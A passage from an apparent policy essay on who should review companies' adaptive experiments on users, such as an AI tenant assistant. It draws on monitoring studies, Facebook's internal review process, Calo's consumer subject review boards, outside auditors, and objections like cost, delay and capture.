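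Monitoring can check these limits automatically. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Oralytics and MiWaves teams classified faults. Red faults affect participants' experience or ruin the data, yellow ones stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green ones need only documentation. Both teams checked for probabilities outside the permitted range and for unreasonable numbers of messages, and found neither.

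The researchers did find problems they hadn't expected. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants but didn't update the algorithm's list, so one participant got the option meant for another. In the tenant's assistant, a similar mix-up could send a personal question to someone who had refused such questions. Before approving the experiment, the reviewer should ask to see tests of such failures, which the company can run on simulated users.

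The choice of outcomes needs as much attention as the choice of moves. ADAPT's algorithm will aim to improve how people feel about being active, which participants report in a weekly survey. Liu and colleagues also model a slower effect, in which repeated suggestions make the app seem less useful and people feel worse about exercise a week or more later. An assistant that measures success only by whether the tenant accepts the letter would miss such a delayed effect. The next-day survey would detect some of it, and the company could repeat the survey after a month.

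Engagement can be an acceptable reward. MiWaves rewarded its algorithm when people engaged with the app and its messages, on the theory that the app could help only people who used it. But the trial had a separate goal, reducing cannabis use, so the researchers could judge the algorithm by more than engagement. A company that measures only engagement can't do that.

Logs let others check whether the company followed the policy. In one HeartSteps deployment, recent step counts sometimes arrived late and the algorithm used estimates instead. The system didn't save the estimates, and the real counts later filled the gaps, so researchers couldn't reconstruct some of the algorithm's decisions. Ghosh and Gullapalli's team recommends saving the exact data behind each decision, including any estimates and the random seed (the number needed to repeat the same random draws). For the tenant's assistant,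 the log should contain the inputs the policy used, such as the type of request, but not the tenant's messages.

Some changes shouldn't wait for a new review. During the trial, the MiWaves developers discovered that the algorithm was getting the time of day wrong. They corrected it, tested the new version and recorded when they switched to it. A company should also be free to fix an error or remove a harmful question at once and tell the reviewer afterwards. But a new language model should be reviewed before it is used, even if the four moves stay the same, because it may word the same personal question more bluntly or follow it with another.

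### Who should do the reviewing?

#### IRBs

Google's use of Advarra shows that a company doesn't need a university to get an IRB's approval. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that independent boards are less exposed to pressure from an institution's leaders than a university's own board is. Independent boards also compete on speed and service, and gain expertise by reviewing many similar studies.

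That competition creates its own conflict of interest, because the company is the board's customer and could take its next study to a more lenient board. An IRB also needs members who understand how the reward shapes what an algorithm learns. A board that read only the text of the four questions could approve them without realising that the algorithm would learn to ask whichever one sold upgrades.

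#### Company boards

Facebook's process is the best documented. After the emotional contagion scandal, the company promised that a wider and more senior group would review its research more extensively. A commentary on the website of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) welcomed Facebook's plan to keep publishing research but found it impossible to evaluate the ethics of the promised review.

Two Facebook employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, published more details in a 2016 paper. It describes a standing committee of five employees, including experts in law, ethics, communications and policy, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You* reported that Jackman said the process was largely a response to feedback.

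At Facebook, a manager can approve a relatively innocuous study, while one on a sensitive topic such as mental health goes to an internal review committee, according to Consumerist's *Facebook Now Has An Internal Panel Reviewing Research On You* (2016). The committee considers the risks and benefits, and whether users might expect Facebook to use their data in that way. Studies of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, also go to the committee, and the person leading a study can refer any proposal to it, according to Facebook (2016).

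This is a sensible way to handle thousands of tests. A manager would decide on the question about formality, and the committee would review the question about sleep. But an exploration policy may start out harmless and become sensitive once it learns to treat some people differently. The manager who approved it might never look at it again, so the policy needs limits and triggers for a new review.

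Facebook was not alone. Tsai (2015), in *Disrupting IRB*, described an ethics review system that Microsoft Research built for its web researchers.

Little public evidence shows how often company reviewers stop or change an experiment, and the evidence that exists isn't reassuring. Meta's reviewers accepted its terms of service as transparent enough for its study of abusive accounts, and OpenAI released HH despite its own testers' doubts. Reviewers need the power to block an experiment as well as comment on it.

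AI companies have recently disclosed more about their formal studies than about their product tests. An outside IRB approved Google's Fitbit trial, which recruited volunteers and produced a scientific paper. That approval doesn't show who, if anyone, reviews an adaptive experiment that Google runs simply to improve a product.

#### Calo's consumer subject review boards

Ryan Calo proposed a middle course in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (Calo, 2013), a year before the Facebook scandal. He argued that ordinary IRBs wouldn't suit companies, which have to work quickly and at scale, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. He also thought it odd that academics needed permission for studies meant to help people, while a company could use the same techniques on thousands of consumers for profit without permission.

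Under his plan, the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Commerce or industry itself would commission a report on the ethics of consumer research, as Congress did with the Belmont Report. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees with varied training, which would follow rules set in advance. The committee would quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers and look more closely at others, such as a study of how many advertisements cinema audiences will tolerate before they demand a refund.

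Facebook's committee looks much like one of Calo's boards, except that Facebook wrote its own standards. Outsiders can point out a board's mistakes when its principles are public, but a board that applies private principles can redefine what is acceptable. According to Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, Calo later said that Facebook would have fared better with a review board because it would have had established criteria and a record of when and why it approved the study.

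Calo called his proposal a thought experiment and expected it to be "rife with opportunities to pervert and game the system", but he thought the discipline of reviewing projects would still do some good. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule* presents a 2015 paper by Polonetsky, Tene and Jerome that builds on his proposal.

#### Outside auditors

An auditor would check afterwards whether the company had done what it promised. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams showed that this is technically feasible by recalculating their algorithms' updates from stored data and confirming that the results matched the logs. An auditor could do the same for the four-move assistant and search for any personal question that went to someone who hadn't opted in.

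SSRC's *A New Standard of Scholarly and Ethical Review for Networked Data Research* describes a system in which independent scholars reviewed proposals to study Facebook data, and the company had no part in the selection. This is only a partial precedent, because the system covered access to data rather than live experiments. An audit would come too late to protect the first people affected, so it can't replace approval in advance.

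The best arrangement for the four-move assistant probably combines these. A company board following published principles could approve the questions about formality and the landlord's likely reply. An outside IRB should decide on the personal questions, and an auditor should check the logs for both sets of questions.

### Would review do more harm than good?

Full review of every product test would be too expensive, so cost is the most obvious objection. A reviewer can reduce it by approving a whole class of experiments at once, such as any test of tone or length that uses no sensitive topics and ends within 30 days. One approval of an exploration policy also covers millions of conversations. Monitoring costs more than approval, though much of that work has to happen anyway. The Oralytics team had little time to build its checks and later spent more staff time investigating faults. The MiWaves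 team built more detailed checks at the start and could fix problems faster.

Companies also worry about delay. Advarra, the IRB for Google's trial, approved it in April 2023, ten months before recruitment began. We can't tell from those dates how long the review took, but they suggest that other preparations can take longer. Even a two-week wait would still be a serious burden for an engineer who wants to compare two ways of asking about formality, and the risk is too small to justify it. The scheme therefore needs quick approval for mild experiments.

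Capture is harder to prevent. Employees who review their colleagues' work may want to please the same executives, and a communications expert on the committee may worry more about headlines than about tenants. Outside members with a veto would help, as would publishing a short summary of each decision. Paying an outside IRB from an industry fund, rather than letting each company choose and pay its own, would weaken the incentive to be lenient. These measures would make poor decisions easier to notice but wouldn't always prevent them.

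The most serious objection to review is that it may lead companies to hide their experiments. A company can avoid a voluntary system by calling everything product development and publishing nothing, as some people feared after the Facebook scandal. As an incentive, Calo suggested that approval from a sufficiently robust and transparent board might form the basis of a safe harbour, meaning some protection from action by the Federal Trade Commission. This would appeal to companies that expect scrutiny, but not to those that think nobody will find out.

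Only a legal duty would work for that company, and that duty would have to depend on what the company does to its users rather than on whether it calls the work research or plans to publish it. Regulators would also need access to the logs. A company could still break the law in secret, but it would have to keep the experiment out of its own engineers' records as well as hide it from its users.
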